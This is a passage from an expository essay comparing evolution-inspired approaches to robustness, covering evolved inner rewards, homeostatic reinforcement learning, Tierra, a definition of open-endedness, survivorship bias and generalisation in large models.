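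The creature learned through reinforcement learning, using an inner reward that depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 such reward functions, running each through many lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and compared the fitness the creatures achieved. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

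A hungry creature therefore lost an extra 0.04 points per step for being thirsty, although thirst did not count towards its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because if it was too large, the creatures kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

The most obvious reward, positive when the creature was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that this was because it contained no penalties. A small penalty encourages exploration by making actions the creature has already tried look worse than untried ones. In theory, this kind of learner eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it has, so the right inner reward probably helps mostly by speeding up learning within a limited lifetime. Water was worth having in every world, so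 natural selection could supply that knowledge, while each creature learned where the water was in its own world.

In a second experiment, food was inside two boxes and escaped unless the creature ate it immediately after opening a box. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the creature's life, so its fitness could not increase during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still made opening a box mildly attractive. Creatures with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready to eat the food when it appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play and curiosity.

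These experiments show that the best inner reward can differ from the fitness measure. They don't show that a filter alone would find that reward, because the researchers wrote the fitness measure and used it to compare every candidate. The winning reward also suits only worlds like those in which it was selected. For example, if thirst no longer prevented eating, trips for water would waste time.

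### Reward as a return to balance

Homeostasis is the process of keeping things like temperature and body water within safe limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used it to define reward. Each bodily variable hᵢ has an ideal value, or set point, h*ᵢ. The animal's drive D measures how far its whole internal state H is from the set points:

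D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers m and n determine how strongly large deviations count. If an action changes the internal state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If body water is the only variable, with a set point of 100 units, and m and n both equal 1, then drive is the distance from 100. An animal at 70 that drinks 20 units gets a reward of |100 − 70| − |100 − 90| = 20. Another 20 units would take it to 110, which is as far from the set point as 90, so the reward would be 0. A third 20 units would take it to 130, for a reward of −20.

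With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance. Ten units of water are then worth 900 − 400 = 500 to an animal at 70 but only 100 to one at 90, which fits the observation that hungrier rats work harder for food. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later applied the same idea to salt appetite, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applied it to eating habits over longer periods.

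Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of the animal's deviations from its set points. Discounting is essential here, although it causes problems for a reward of one point per step survived. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that nearly died of thirst before recovering would score the same as one that drank immediately.

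A reward of this kind also gives warning before death. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point without knowing which direction was better, and moved one unit at a time. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units away, because each step in the wrong direction brought a small punishment. This protects an animal from dangers that develop gradually, such as thirst, but not from a cliff or a deadly mushroom, where the first mistake may be fatal.

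The reward is also a proxy that can fail. Animals have to judge food and drink before they digest them, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates K from taste and smell. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. Animals also seek out saccharin because it tastes sweet, although it has no calories and doesn't relieve their hunger. The theory also doesn't explain where the set points come from. As Hamidi and Deacon point out, Keramati and Gutkin leave that to evolution, so homeostasis still depends on past natural selection.

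### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, tried to start evolution in a computer without specifying what counted as fit. His system, Tierra, began with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Copies competed for processor time and for space in a memory that could hold about 750 of them. Random errors changed some of the instructions, and when the memory filled, the system deleted old or faulty programs.

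Shorter programs that reproduced faster soon appeared. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, while the largest had more than 23,000. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, followed by hosts that were immune to them and "hyper-parasites" that stole processor time. Some hyper-parasites came to depend on one another and could reproduce only in groups. Others then slipped in between the cooperating programs and got them to copy the wrong code. Ray had planned none of this, and it is a good small-scale example of organisms creating new situations for one another.

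But Ray had to design the world carefully. Almost any random change to ordinary computer code stops it working, so he invented a simpler language that tolerated errors. He also wrote the first self-copying program by hand. Hamidi and Deacon note that selection can't begin until something reproduces with variation, and that how this first happens needs a separate explanation. The fastest programs were much simpler than their ancestor, so selection for persistence did not generally favour intelligence.

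Later systems such as Avida and Polyworld also let simulated creatures compete and evolve. Lehman and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that nobody yet knew how to build a simulated world whose evolution stays inventive for very long. They also knew of no one who had tested whether such worlds produce creatures that can cope with the unforeseen. Even if such worlds did, the creatures might not be easy to use outside the simulation.

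### A definition of open-endedness

Ray said his creatures showed open-ended evolution, but researchers have used the term in many ways. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition that depends on an observer. The observer watches a system produce a sequence of things, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E denote an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

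- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ that is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: seeing more items always makes a given future item easier to predict, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose an engineering student's average errors look like this:

| Designs seen so far | Error on the 20th design | Error on the 50th design |
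|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 15 | 2 | 5 |

The errors increase from left to right, as novelty requires, and decrease from top to bottom, as learnability requires. A mouse would find the designs new but learn nothing from them. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because nothing more surprising appears once the observer knows every dot is random. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated random patterns, it fails the learnability condition because earlier patterns don't help predict the next one.

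No observer can watch forever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. One example is AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. It kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month. The novelty then began to level off because of the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. Hughes and colleagues also count AlphaGo, the Go program, as open-ended, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from.

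AlphaGo's world was closed, though, since the rules of Go never changed. A process can therefore be open-ended by this definition without preparing anything for an open world, because the definition requires its products to be new and learnable but not to survive.

Reinforcement learning can also use part of the evolutionary approach. For example, developers can train racing drones against a large and changing set of opponents, including older versions of the same drones, so that progress by one drone creates new problems for the others. But the drones still learn from a reward that somebody wrote, and their environment is also closed if the course and the rules stay the same.

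### Extinct species and the cost of selection

The case for evolution relies heavily on examples of success, which are the ones people notice. Suppose ships carry 1,000 foreign species into a lake and each has a 1% chance of establishing itself. About ten will spread, and anyone who studies only those ten will conclude that animals adapt remarkably well to new places. Judging how robust success like the mussel's is would require knowing how many other species arrived and died.

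Most species that have ever lived are extinct. This fits Lehman and colleagues' account, which depends on the failures, and they also argue that extinctions can speed up later evolution. But because most species die out, evolution's record supports claims about life as a whole much better than claims about any one species. It is fairer to compare a single driving system to a single species, which may do well for a long time and then disappear.

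Evolution also had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms. If a useful change takes 10,000 generations, and each generation of robots needs only a day of testing to show which ones fail, the process takes 27 years. A simulator would be faster, but selection could then remove only designs that fail in situations the simulator can produce. Designers would then have to anticipate dangers again, unless competing agents create enough new ones, as they did in Tierra.

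Filtering in the real world is often unacceptable. For example, a company couldn't release 1,000 different driving systems and keep only those that caused no deaths. It could instead have many systems ride along with human drivers, record what each would have done, and discard those that made bad choices in rare situations. This would be much safer, but it wouldn't show how the situation on the road changes once the system is driving.

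### Large models

Another objection is that evolution may owe its success to an ability to generalise that large neural networks already have. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues that natural selection is a learning algorithm. On this view, the connections between genes are its adjustable parameters, past environments are its training data, and new environments are the test. A nervous system could evolve to recognise either the exact outline of a rattlesnake or snakes in general, but only the second would help with a new species.

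A learning system with just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly memorises that data and does badly on anything new. With many more parameters, its errors on new data often fall again, contrary to what researchers once expected. This pattern is called double descent. One explanation is that a large system can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find the simpler ones. Frank infers that organisms with more complex gene regulation should also find more general solutions. He predicts that yeast will generalise better than bacteria, and animals and plants better than single cells.

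If he is right, evolution has more in common with anticipate-and-train than Lehman and colleagues suggest, and making models larger could also provide some of the same robustness. He cites earlier work in which circuits that evolved under varying conditions also coped with new ones. But his article presents no new data, and his predictions still need testing. Recognising an unfamiliar snake is also an easier kind of generalisation than dealing with a danger unlike any before.

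Large models have made progress on unfamiliar tasks since Lehman and colleagues wrote. GPT-6 Astra's results on the games of ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines need something like natural selection before they can handle anything new. Lehman and colleagues expected better reasoning to help, but thought it wouldn't be enough, because people can reason carefully while assuming that nothing unforeseen will happen. They raise a related problem with training on human preferences, where developers often use a second model to predict which answers people will like. That model may give an original solution a low score because the solution resembles nothing the model was trained on.

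Their proposal to present training text in date order suggests a way to compare the two approaches. Researchers could train one large model on everything written up to a certain year, then use the same total computing power to select another from many competing models that had been given each year's text in turn. If the selected model did no better on text from the following years, there would be much less reason to imitate evolution.
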